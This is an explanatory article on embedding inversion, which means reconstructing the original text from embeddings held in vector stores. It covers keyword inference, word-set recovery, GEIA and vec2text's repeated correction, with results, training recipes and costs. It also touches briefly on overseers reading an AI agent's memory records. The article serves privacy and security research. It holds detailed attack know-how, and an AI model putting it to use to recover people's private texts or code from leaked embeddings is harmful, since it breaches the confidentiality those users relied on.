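# Reconstructing text from dense embeddings in vector stores

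## Vector stores, embeddings and the task of reading them back

Embedding inversion means recovering a text, word for word or approximately, from its embedding. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. Search engines, question-answering systems and AI agents use embeddings to find passages by meaning instead of by keyword. They keep these embeddings, often millions of them, in vector stores, which are databases that return the embeddings nearest to a query.

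Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 92% of a set of short passages exactly from their embeddings. Their result casts doubt on an assumption that Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe as common and implicit among people who build systems with vector stores. The assumption is that an embedding keeps the meaning of a text but discards its wording, so nobody could rebuild the original.

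### From text to numbers

Before an encoder can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Thirty-two tokens make about 25 English words. The encoder gives each token a vector and passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic. It then typically averages them into one, as Jack Morris explains in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*. The resulting vector has the same length whether the text was a four-word note or a full paragraph. GTR-base, an encoder with openly available weights, produces 768 numbers, Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 by default.

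No single number in the list has a meaning that a person could look up. Training constrains only how embeddings lie relative to one another, so the informative thing is a comparison between two of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To compute cosine similarity, one multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library Sentence Transformers, gives an example. Under one compact encoder, "The weather is lovely today." and "It's so sunny outside!" have a cosine similarity of 0.67, although they share no content words. "He drove to the stadium."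 has a similarity of only 0.10 with the first sentence and 0.14 with the second.

### How a vector store answers a query

The most common use of a vector store is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The operator first cuts the documents into chunks, runs each chunk through the encoder and stores the embeddings. When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into an embedding, and the store finds the k embeddings most similar to it, by cosine similarity or a related measure. A second model may re-order these candidates. The software then fetches the original chunks and adds them to the language model's prompt.

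The chunking step determines how much text each embedding represents. Mu and colleagues describe chunk size as a compromise, because large chunks blur the central point of a passage and small ones break up its sense. An operator chooses the size to suit search, and anyone who later tries to read the embeddings has to work with chunks of that size.

Vector stores differ in what they keep with each embedding. In a vector index on Pinecone, a hosted vector store, each record has an ID, an embedding and metadata. Customers can include the original text in the metadata or leave it out.

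### One record from an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools, and it often needs to remember things between sessions. Developers commonly give it a vector store to write to and search. Letta's *Passages*, part of the reference manual for its agent-building platform, lists the fields of one memory record. The table shows the main fields, with invented values.

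| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| text | The remembered passage in plain words | Dana told the agent to book two seats for Friday |
| embedding | The list of numbers, or nothing | 0.021, −0.034, 0.008, … |
| embedding_config | The encoder's name, its provider and the number of dimensions | text-embedding-3-small, openai, 1536 |
| id, archive_id | Identifiers of the passage and of the archive it belongs to | passage-7f3, archive-02 |
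| created_at, updated_at | Times of writing and of the last change | 2 March 2026, 09:14 |
| created_by_id, file_name | The user who made the record; the file it came from, if any | user-118; none |
| tags, metadata | Labels and any further details | travel; priority: low |

This design requires the text and makes the embedding optional, so anyone with access to the record can read the text. Weaviate's *Memories* describes an even simpler record for the company's agent-memory product, with an identifier, the content ("The user prefers dark mode"), a topic and a group. Inversion becomes relevant when the text field is missing. The embedding_config field is then one of the most useful in the record, since most inversion methods start from knowing which encoder computed the embedding.

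### Why some stores hold no text

Data owners usually leave the text out to keep it from the company that runs the store. In the setup Morris and colleagues describe, the owner sends only embeddings to the hosted service. The service returns the index number of the best match, and the owner looks up the matching document on its own machine. Elaasar and Lopes point to a second motive, data minimisation. A firm required to keep as little personal data as possible may delete the texts and keep the embeddings, believing that it has complied.

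Cursor, a commercial code editor with built-in AI, uses embeddings to search customers' code. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, the company's servers hold a customer's code briefly to compute embeddings, then discard it. They keep only the embeddings, line numbers and scrambled file paths. When the user asks a question, the server embeds the question, finds the nearest stored embeddings and sends the matching paths and line numbers back to the editor. The editor then reads those lines from the user's disk.

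Cursor tells its customers that the stored embeddings "can't be reverse-engineered back to source code". Its security page, as quoted by Willison (2025), was more cautious and acknowledged that researchers had reversed embeddings in some cases. Cursor judged such an attack "somewhat difficult" against its own store because known attacks needed access to the encoder and worked on short strings, but it granted that an intruder could definitely learn things about the code. CloudBees, which uses embeddings of code to choose which software tests to run, makes a stronger claim in *Data privacy and protection*. It says that the conversion is mathematically lossy and that nobody can recover the original "in any practical sense".

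Neural network layers can preserve or destroy information about their input but never add any, and some common operations do destroy some. Recovering a text requires enough information to distinguish it from other plausible texts, and a rough count suggests that an embedding has ample room for this. Morris calculates in The Gradient that 768 numbers at 32 bits each come to 24,576 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs 15 bits, so a 32-token passage needs 480, about a fiftieth of the embedding's size. Size is therefore not the obstacle for a sentence or two, although perfect recovery must become impossible beyond some length because the embedding's size is fixed. The calculation also does not show that the encoder uses the available room well.

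### Inversion as a search problem

Write f for the encoder, x for the unknown text and e = f(x) for the embedding found in the store. Morris and colleagues define the task as finding the text x̂ whose own embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e:

x̂ = arg max over x of cos(f(x), e)

"Arg max" means the value of x that maximizes the expression. If a candidate reaches a similarity of exactly 1, the searcher takes it to be the original. This works only if collisions (different texts with the same embedding) are rare, because no method can distinguish such texts from the embedding alone. Morris reports finding no collisions in his experiments.

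*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) defines the same task as learning a function that approximates the inverse of f. It distinguishes token-level inversion, which identifies the words that occurred, from sentence-level inversion, which recovers the whole sentence in order.

The search that the definition suggests, embedding every possible text and keeping the best match, would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^144 strings of 32 tokens. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take over 10^135 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

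Almost all of those strings are gibberish, which narrows the search. After "Dana told the agent to book two", a reader expects seats, rooms, tickets or one of a few dozen other nouns, and a language model learns from its training text to predict the same words. Even if only 30 continuations are plausible at each position, about 10^47 passages remain, so the search must also use the embedding to find the original.

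There are two ways to reconstruct a text from its embedding e. The first is to train an inverter, a model that generates text from an embedding. Anyone who can send texts to the encoder can collect as many pairs of text and embedding as time and budget allow, and a language model trained on these pairs learns which texts are likely for a given e. The second is re-embedding, which means running a guess through the encoder and measuring how close the result is to the target embedding. Because encoders place similar texts close together, a partly right guess tends to score better than a wrong one, so the searcher can tell whether a change has helped. Morris and colleagues compared 1,000 reconstructions with their originals and found very few whose embeddings were close to the target but which shared little wording with the original.

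Cursor's description of its embeddings as "one-way" is misleading. Cryptographers design one-way hashes, such as those that protect stored passwords, so that changing a single letter scrambles the whole output and an attacker can't tell when a guess is close. An encoder instead has to place similar texts near each other, because search by meaning depends on it. This also lets an attacker work toward the original text by refining guesses whose embeddings are close to the stored one.

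### Scoring a reconstruction

Suppose the stored embedding came from the sentence in the table, *Dana told the agent to book two seats for Friday*, and an inverter outputs *Dana told the agent to book two rooms for Monday*. Each sentence has ten words, and two of the words in the inverter's output are wrong. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

Exact match is the share of texts recovered without error. This text was not recovered perfectly, so it contributes 0. Researchers differ slightly on what counts as an error. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces, so texts they count as exact matches may still differ from the originals in those ways.

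Token F1 measures the overlap between the tokens of the guess and those of the original, ignoring order. Eight of the ten guessed tokens occur in the original (precision 0.8), and eight of the ten original tokens occur in the guess (recall 0.8). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

Since order plays no part, the original sentence written backwards would get a perfect 1.0.

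BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 from machine translation research, also takes word order into account. It counts shared runs of words, normally up to four words long. In the example, eight of the ten single words match, along with six of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and four of the seven runs of four. The geometric mean of these shares gives a BLEU of about 66. BLEU also penalizes guesses shorter than the original. The backwards sentence scores 0 because it shares no pairs with the original.

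None of the three measures gives extra weight to the words that matter. The inverter in the example got 80% of the tokens right but missed both what Dana wanted and when. A free paraphrase could keep the booking and the day yet score badly on all three. Some researchers therefore add measures of meaning. Elaasar and Lopes use BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the two texts token by token in context. They warn that a high score does not show that the inverter recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

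### Who wants the text back

A thief who has copied a vector store wants to know what the customers wrote. The storage provider might want to know too. It holds the embeddings legitimately but never received the texts, and in Morris's example it could be tempted to sell what it learns to advertisers. An overseer, a person or system responsible for checking what an AI agent does and stores, may want to read the embeddings to find out what the agent has kept for later use.

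Nearly all the research takes the attacker's perspective. Mu and colleagues class inversion as an attack on confidentiality. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) treats it as a threat to the storage layer that exposes data even when the raw text is inaccessible. Elaasar and Lopes assume an adversary who has some embeddings, knows which encoder produced them and can run other texts through it, but cannot see the original texts or the encoder's internals.

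Some research on reading embeddings is not only about security. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, also give inversion a scientific purpose, which is to help determine how much of a text's meaning an embedding retains. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, distinguish work that assumes an attacker from work that tries to understand and control what embeddings encode. Their model, which describes and compares clinical trials from embeddings alone, belongs to the second group, and they built it partly to make embeddings more transparent.

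Published success rates for attacks that reconstruct text from stolen embeddings also indicate how well an overseer could read an agent's records. A defence that halves the thief's success rate halves the overseer's too. If the agent's records resemble the texts in the experiment, the published rates are closer to a minimum than a maximum for an overseer, who can run any attack open to a thief and may have better access to the encoder. But an overseer can tolerate less failure. A thief gains from recovering one password out of a thousand records, whereas an overseer who recovers only one record could miss a problem in the other 999.

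## Early methods that recover words or a rough sentence in one pass

Researchers who first attacked sentence embeddings sought only partial information about the text. In 2020, Pan, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* that an attacker could use an embedding to infer whether the original text contained a chosen keyword. They studied models such as Google's BERT, which developers had begun to use as ready-made encoders. According to the survey *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), the attacker gathers texts similar to the hidden ones and trains a classifier to identify which contain the keyword. A follow-up, *Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models*, describes this approach as highly accurate but limited, because it considers only one sensitive word.

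Pan and colleagues also recovered parts of texts that follow a fixed format the attacker already knows. Their methods can answer narrow questions, such as whether any record mentions a certain client, but they can't recover words the attacker didn't think to look for.

### Recovering a set of words

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover all the words of a sentence, in any order, without assuming a pattern or a chosen keyword. They left the recovery of exact sequences as an open problem. Their targets were 100,000 sentences from a large collection of books, and they tested four encoders. They trained two themselves, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) and a three-layer Transformer (the kind of network behind current language models). The other two were BERT and its relative ALBERT, both public models with 12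 layers.

Their first method needs white-box access, which means having the encoder's weights and internal activations. It starts from a candidate text x̂ and changes it until its embedding matches the target:

minimise over x̂: ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖²

Such problems are usually solved with gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in the input would change the error, then takes a small step that reduces it. Words can't be changed in small steps, because nothing lies halfway between "seats" and "rooms". Song and Raghunathan therefore put a weighted blend of all the word vectors in the vocabulary at each position of the candidate. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and a setting called the temperature pushes each blend towards a single word. When the search ends, the method outputs the word with the largest weight at each position.

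This direct search recovered over half the words from the LSTM and almost none from BERT. Song and Raghunathan suggest that the upper layers of a deep network represent a text more abstractly, so the search finds synonyms and related words instead. To get around this, they trained a linear map from the final embedding to the average of the sentence's word vectors, which is the encoder's lowest layer, and then looked for a small set of words whose vectors add up to that average.

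Their second approach needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send texts to the encoder and see their embeddings. The attacker embeds a few hundred thousand sentences and trains an inverter on the resulting pairs. One version, multi-label classification, predicts separately for each word in the vocabulary whether it appears in the text. Another, multi-set prediction, uses a recurrent network that predicts one word at a time based on the embedding and the words it has already predicted.

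The table gives their F1 scores as percentages, for inverters trained on sentences from the same collection of books.

| Encoder | Direct search (white-box) | Search through averaged word vectors (white-box) | Multi-label classification (black-box) | Multi-set prediction (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.7 | 60.0 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 35.6 | 62.8 | 39.5 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 0.9 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 59.8 |
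| ALBERT | 3.1 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 74.3 |

Later papers often cite this work for the claim that attackers can recover 50 to 70% of the words in a sentence. The abstract gives that range and equates it with F1 scores of 0.5 to 0.7. But F1 also depends on precision. The share of words recovered is recall, which ranged from 56% to 72% for multi-set prediction.

Access to the encoder's weights helped less than one might expect. Multi-set prediction, which does not use them, beat both white-box searches on every encoder except the small Transformer. The attacker also did not need training text from the same source, since F1 fell by only two to five points when Song and Raghunathan trained the multi-set inverter on Wikipedia sentences and tested it on the books.

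### From a set of words to a sentence

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that a set of words does not show the order of the words or how many times each occurred. For example, the set {Alice, likes, Bob} fits both "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice". They also found that both word-set inverters mostly returned stop words, such as "the", "to" and "my". On their two main datasets, both inverters recovered less than 3% of the named entities, such as the names of people, places and organisations.

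Their alternative, the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), uses a language model to write the sentence. A model such as GPT-2 turns each token of a text into a vector and predicts the next token from the vectors so far. GEIA places the sentence embedding before the first token's vector. If the embedding's size doesn't match that of the token vectors, one extra layer converts it. The model, here called the decoder, predicts the first token from the embedding alone, the second from the embedding and the first token, and so on until it produces an end marker.

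To train the decoder, the attacker embeds many known sentences and minimises this loss:

L = − Σ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Each term penalizes the decoder for giving a low probability to the true token wᵢ, given the embedding and all the true tokens before it. The encoder stays fixed, and the attacker needs only black-box access to it. Li and colleagues trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 from random weights in about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards.

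They attacked five encoders on two datasets. PersonaChat contains small talk in sentences of about 12 words. QNLI contains questions and sentences drawn from Wikipedia, which average about 18 words and contain many names. GEIA reproduced 13 to 19% of PersonaChat sentences exactly, ignoring punctuation, but fewer than 1% of those in QNLI.

GEIA's incorrect reconstructions still read well. From embeddings of "I love playing the cello! It relaxes me!", it reproduced the sentence with "violin" in place of "cello" under two of the encoders and "clarinet" under a third. For a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, it usually recovered the population and the year but got the city wrong in seven of ten attempts, substituting places such as Tucson, Mexico City and Florida. A reader who saw only the output would have no reason to doubt the violin or Tucson, but could still learn roughly what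 the record was about.

GEIA also needs many training pairs. On a set of film-review sentences with about 67,000 training examples, Li and colleagues found that it often repeated stop words and had an F1 of 18, compared with 33 for multi-set prediction. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* tests a harder case, in which the attacker had only 8,000 leaked pairs and could not query the encoder for more. GEIA's ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, was then 0.13 to 0.15 on QNLI. Li and colleagues had reached 0.30 to 0.35 with about 209,000 training sentences. The drop is large, but the comparison is loose because the encoders and decoders were not all the same.

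### The 2025 reproduction

Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, repeated the experiments of Li and colleagues with the same encoders and datasets. GEIA's F1 scores were within about two points of the original results, but the baselines' scores were not. The table shows the range across the five encoders, in percent.

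| Measure | PersonaChat, original | PersonaChat, reproduction | QNLI, original | QNLI, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, GEIA | 53–63 | 53–63 | 34–37 | 32–36 |
| Token F1, multi-set prediction | 36–41 | 50–57 | 30–34 | 35–39 |
| Named entities recovered, GEIA | 28–56 | 26–51 | 15–18 | 12–17 |
| Named entities recovered, multi-set prediction | under 1 | under 2 | under 3 | under 3 |

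In the reproduction, GEIA's lead on PersonaChat shrank from 13–24 points to 3–9, and on QNLI the older method scored higher for all five encoders. Tragoudaras and colleagues report that the baseline settings in the published code differed from those in the paper, and they mention random variation as another possible cause. They consider the claim that GEIA achieves higher word overlap than earlier attacks only partly supported.

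Multi-set prediction matched or beat GEIA on overlap in QNLI but recovered almost no named entities, so its score must come largely from common words. GEIA is therefore more useful for reading a vector store, though F1 alone would not show this.

Tragoudaras and colleagues also asked whether a recovered name might come from the encoder's training data. They took sentences that they say the encoders had seen in training, replaced the names with placeholders, and embedded the masked versions. The GEIA decoder assigned the original names a higher probability than plausible substitutes when given these embeddings, but rated the two about equally without them. The researchers conclude that the encoders leak training data, but they tested no sentences from outside that data, so the names may have been inferable from the remaining words. In either case, an inverter could output a correct-looking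 name that the embedded text never contained.

### Both methods on 32-token passages

Morris and colleagues later used both approaches as baselines on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base. They also trained their own one-pass inverter on about five million passages.

| One-pass method | Token F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word set, after Song and Raghunathan | 51 | 0.3 | 0% |
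| GPT-2 decoder, after Li and colleagues | 47 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Morris and colleagues' own inverter | 67 | 31.9 | 0% |

An F1 near 50 with a BLEU near zero means that an inverter recovered about half the words but almost none of the phrases. Suppose an inverter turns the previous section's sentence, *Dana told the agent to book two seats for Friday*, into *On Friday the agent had two seats for Dana*. Seven words match, which gives an F1 of 74. BLEU is 0 because no run of four words matches, and the output no longer mentions the request to the agent. The word-set method inevitably gets a low BLEU because its output has no word order. GEIA writes sentences, so its low BLEU means that it lost the original phrasing.

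The figures for GEIA look far worse than those Li and colleagues reported, which were BLEU scores of 16 to 23 on PersonaChat. Most of the gap probably comes from the texts, since a 32-token passage is about twice as long as a line of PersonaChat and encyclopaedia prose is less predictable than small talk. Li and colleagues scored only 4 to 5 BLEU on QNLI, which also comes from Wikipedia. They also did not test GTR-base as an encoder. Song and Raghunathan worked with single sentences from books and with older encoders.

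Baseline scores also vary depending on who runs them. In the 2025 reproduction, multi-set prediction scored up to 21 points higher than Li and colleagues had reported for the same encoder and data. The 51 and 47 are therefore rough values, and the four-point difference is little evidence of which method is better. The absence of exact matches is harder to attribute to settings, because Morris and colleagues' own inverter also had none, despite scoring much better on the other measures.

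### Why one pass stalls

A one-pass inverter produces a text without comparing that text's embedding to the target. If it picks "rooms" instead of "seats" in the sentence about Dana, every later word has to fit that choice. Re-embedding the finished sentence would reveal a gap between its embedding and the target, but the method doesn't include this step and has no way to use the gap to replace the wrong word.

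The decoder is trained to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. In use, it predicts from tokens it generated itself, so one mistake can lead to others. The training loss also never measures the distance between the embedding of the whole output and the target embedding.

One remedy is to generate several complete guesses, re-embed them and keep the one whose embedding is closest to the target. This helps little when every guess contains an error. Morris and colleagues tried it with their own one-pass inverter. With beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step, BLEU rose from 31.9 to 34.5 and exact matches from 0% to 1%. With random sampling, BLEU fell to 25.3.

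Morris and colleagues then measured how much feedback helps during revision. They trained two versions of the corrector, the model that revises guesses in their vec2text method, and gave only one of them the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds, the version with feedback had recovered 52.0% of the 32-token passages exactly, up from 1.5% at the start. The version without feedback reached 4.2% after the same number of rounds.

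## Recovering a passage by repeated correction

Unlike one-pass methods, Vec2text revises its first guess. It embeds the guess and gives the result, along with the target embedding, to a second model that rewrites the guess. It repeats this up to 50 times in the original experiments. In The Gradient, Morris calls this "learned optimization" because a trained model chooses each step, and each step should bring the text's embedding closer to the target, as in a numerical search. The method needs only black-box access to the encoder, since it never uses the encoder's weights or gradients.

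### Training the inverter and the corrector

Inverting an encoder with vec2text requires training two models for that encoder. Morris and colleagues got their best results on GTR-base.

1. They took five million Wikipedia passages, cut each to 32 tokens and ran them through the encoder, which gave them pairs of text and embedding.
2. They trained the inverter to write each passage from its embedding alone.
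3. They ran the finished inverter on the training passages to get a first guess for each, and re-embedded these guesses.
4. They trained the corrector to write the true passage when given the target embedding, the guess and the guess's embedding.

The pairs are cheap to collect. At OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35. Storing the data is harder. According to the vec2text code repository, embeddings of 8.8 million web passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection, take up 54 GB when made with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Elaasar and Lopes, who trained vec2text on the same collection for text-embedding-3-small, needed about another 192 GB for the inverter's first guesses.

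Both models start from T5-base, a Google language model in which one half reads a sequence and the other half writes a new one. With the layers that vec2text adds, each has about 235 million parameters. T5 expects a sequence of vectors, one per token, whereas an embedding is a single vector. A small network therefore converts it:

EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. W₁ keeps the embedding's dimension unchanged. W₂ expands the result to s times the dimension of a T5 token vector, and the software splits it into s vectors, which T5 processes as if they were tokens. Morris and colleagues set s to 16 because larger values brought diminishing returns in early tests. For GTR-base, this turns 768 numbers into 16 × 768 = 12,288.

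The inverter takes only these 16 vectors as input. The corrector takes a sequence made of four parts. Here, ê is the embedding of the current guess, and ŵ₁ … ŵₙ are the guess's tokens.

| Input to the corrector | Content | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| EmbToSeq(e) | Target embedding | 16 |
| EmbToSeq(ê) | Embedding of the guess | 16 |
| EmbToSeq(e − ê) | Difference between the two | 16 |
| ŵ₁ … ŵₙ | Tokens of the guess | n |

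A 32-token guess gives 80 vectors in total. Each of the first three inputs has its own conversion network. The corrector could in principle compute the difference from the other two embeddings, but supplying it means the corrector doesn't have to.

The corrector's training loss has the same form as GEIA's, with more information to predict from:

L = − Σ log Pr(wᵢ | e, x̂, ê, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The wᵢ are the tokens of the true passage and x̂ is the guess. Suppose the target is the sentence about Dana, and the inverter has written "rooms" for "seats" and "Monday" for "Friday". The corrector receives the wrong sentence, its embedding and the target's embedding, and must produce the target sentence. From millions of such examples, it can learn which changes of wording go with which differences between embeddings.

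In training, the corrector sees only the inverter's first guesses and learns to turn each one directly into the target passage. In use, it also has to correct its own output from earlier rounds. Morris and colleagues found that the first guesses in the training data had a mean cosine similarity of 0.924 to the target but varied widely. A nearly correct guess from a late round therefore still resembles some training examples.

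Morris and colleagues trained each model for 100 passes through the data, which took at most two days on four A6000 graphics cards. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) repeated the training in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*. They found that 100 passes would take about ten days on a single H100, a newer and faster card, and settled for 50. Elaasar and Lopes made only two passes, but over a larger collection, MS MARCO. On five cards, each inverter took 4 to 15 hours to train and each corrector took 28 to 48.

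All this work is specific to one encoder. Elaasar and Lopes attacked two commercial encoders that the original code did not support. They changed little in the code beyond the embedding length and the functions that call the provider, but they had to train a new inverter and corrector for each encoder. A trained pair can be used on any vector store that holds embeddings from its encoder, so the training effort matters less to someone with many stores to read.

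### One passage, round by round

Write x̂ₜ for the guess after t corrections. The simplest version of the loop keeps one guess at a time:

x̂₀ = the inverter's output, given e

êₜ = f(x̂ₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = the corrector's output, given e, x̂ₜ and êₜ

Morris and colleagues illustrate repeated correction with a Wikipedia sentence that gives the artist Nabo Gass's date and place of birth and his occupation. In the table, the inverter wrote the round 1 guess, and the corrector wrote the other three.

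| Text | Cosine similarity to target | Date | Town | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |
| Round 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | an artist |
| Round 2 | 0.99 | b. 18 August 1954 | Egeland | a German painter and glass artist |
| Round 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |
| Round 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist |

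The inverter's first guess got the unusual name, the month and the country right. It missed the day, the year and the town, and left out the painting and the glass. The first correction fixed the year and the description. The second fixed the day and the town, leaving only a missing comma after "August", which the third restored. Even the missing comma evidently changed the embedding enough for the corrector to act on it.

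A guess can have a high similarity score and still get details wrong. Rounds 2 and 3 both score 0.99 to two decimal places, although round 2 has the wrong birthday and the wrong town. Someone who accepted any guess above 0.98 would have stopped a round too early and recorded both errors.

### Keeping several guesses at once

The simple loop is greedy, meaning that it commits to one rewrite per round. If that rewrite leads nowhere, the search has no alternative to fall back on. Ideally, the corrector would weigh every possible earlier guess by its probability:

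p(x̂ₜ₊₁ | e) = Σ p(x̂ₜ | e) · p(x̂ₜ₊₁ | e, x̂ₜ, êₜ)

The sum can't be computed because it runs over all possible texts x̂ₜ. Morris and colleagues approximate it with a sequence-level beam search, which keeps the b best guesses from each round. The corrector generates b rewrites of each guess, for up to b × b candidates. The software embeds them all, discards duplicates and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the stored embedding. It accepts a new guess only if that guess is closer than the one from the previous round. This search ranks finished texts by their closeness to the stored embedding, whereas the beam search in the previous section ranked unfinished sentences by their probability under the language model.

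An example in the vec2text repository shows the difference. The target is the ada-002 embedding of "Jack Morris is a PhD student at Cornell Tech in New York City".

| Search | Output |
|---|---|
| Inverter only | Morris is a PhD student at Cornell University in New York City |
| 20 greedy rounds | Jack Morris is a PhD student in tech at Cornell University in New York City |
| 20 rounds, keeping four guesses | Jack Morris is a PhD student at Cornell Tech in New York City |

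The greedy search found all the right words, including "tech", but had not put them in the right places after 20 rounds. The wider search recovered the sentence exactly. The repository shows the same result for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, but this is weaker evidence because T5's own training data probably contained that passage many times.

Beam search needs many more encoder calls than the greedy loop because every candidate has to be re-embedded. Morris and colleagues' strongest setting, 50 rounds at beam width 8, can require 3,200 re-embeddings for one stored vector (64 candidates per round), compared with about 50 for the greedy loop. The true number is somewhat lower, since the first round starts from fewer guesses and some candidates are duplicates. At 32 tokens per candidate, 3,200 re-embeddings come to 102,400 tokens, or about one US cent at OpenAI's 2023 price. A million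 records would cost about $10,000.

Computing time is likely to be the tighter limit. Zhuang and colleagues needed about four hours on an H100 to invert and score 1,000 passages at this setting, or about 14 seconds per passage. At that rate, a million records would take about 4,000 hours on one card. Elaasar and Lopes used a slower card but ran at most five greedy rounds. They took about two seconds per text for GTR-base and about four for the two commercial encoders, which they had to query over the internet. When the encoder is a commercial service, the searcher also sends it thousands of near-copies of each hidden text, which could matter to an overseer who has promised to keep the records confidential.

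Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, tested how best to use a fixed amount of time, trying beam widths from 1 to 32 and from 1 to 128 rounds. Increasing either one raised BLEU, and when time was short, extra rounds usually helped more than a wider beam. But BLEU gives partial credit for nearly correct text, and the advantage of extra rounds holds less well for exact wording. In Morris and colleagues' results for GTR-base, going from 20 greedy rounds to 50 raised the exact-match rate by less than half a point, while beam search more than doubled it. Someone recovering many records could run the greedy loop on all of them and use beam search only for those whose exact words matter.

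### Results on 32-token passages

The table gives Morris and colleagues' results for two encoders. The GTR-base passages come from Wikipedia and the ada-002 passages from MS MARCO. For each encoder, the training and test texts came from the same collection and had the same maximum length.

| Search | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: token F1 | GTR-base: exact match | ada-002: BLEU | ada-002: token F1 | ada-002: exact match |
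|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter only | 31.9 | 67 | 0% | 26.2 | 61 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0% | 44.1 | 77 | 5.2% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% | 61.9 | 87 | 15.0% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% | 62.3 | 87 | 14.8% |
| 50 corrections, beam width 8 | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 83.4 | 96 | 60.9% |

For GTR-base, a single correction raises BLEU by 19 points but yields no exact matches. Those appear only after many rounds, because even one misplaced comma prevents an exact match. After 50 greedy rounds, about 60% of the passages still contain some error, but the average token F1 is 97, so many of them must be close to the original. The greedy output is often enough to learn what a record is about, but there is more reason to run the wider search when someone needs an exact detail, such as a password or a date.

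Recovery was lower for ada-002 than for GTR-base at every setting with 20 or more rounds. Embeddings from ada-002 have 1,536 numbers, twice as many, so a longer embedding does not by itself make a text easier to recover. The two sets of passages also differ, so the comparison can't show which encoder preserves more of the wording.

The 92% and 60.9% figures are for passages of about 25 words that resemble the training data. Recovery is worse for texts that are longer or less similar to that data.

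### What the corrections depend on

The loop has to re-embed each guess for the corrector to improve it, although skipping this step would take much less computation. In the previous section's comparison, exact match stalled at 4.2% without the guess's embedding and reached 52.0% with it. The version with the embedding was also more accurate from the first correction.

The quality of the first guess mattered very little when Morris and colleagues replaced the inverter's output with other starting texts and ran 20 rounds of correction on 32-token Wikipedia passages.

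| Starting text | Exact match after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| The inverter's guess | 51.6% |
| An unrelated sentence about a motorcycle | 52.0% |
| "the", repeated 32 times | 49.8% |
| Random tokens | 50.0% |

The researchers conclude that the corrector can ignore a useless guess and work from the target embedding alone. In that case, its first round does roughly what the inverter would have done, and the search loses perhaps one round out of 20. Training still requires the inverter, because the corrector learns from the inverter's mistakes. But a better inverter probably wouldn't improve the final result much.

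The figures from these two experiments don't agree with the main results. The greedy loop recovered 52.0% of passages after 50 rounds in the feedback experiment and 51.6% after 20 rounds in the starting-text experiment, while the main table gives 40.6% and 40.2% for what appear to be the same settings. Morris and colleagues do not explain the gap. If each figure rests on 1,000 passages, chance could shift it by about three points either way, too little to account for a difference of 11 points. Seputis and colleagues found signs in the original code repository that the original researchers had used several versions of their models, some never released, and a change of version could explain the gap.

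The conclusion about feedback still holds despite the discrepancy, since even 40% is far above 4.2%. The greedy success rate is less certain. Seputis and colleagues measured 59.1% after 50 rounds with the released weights, so the rate on passages of this kind is likely between 40% and 60%.

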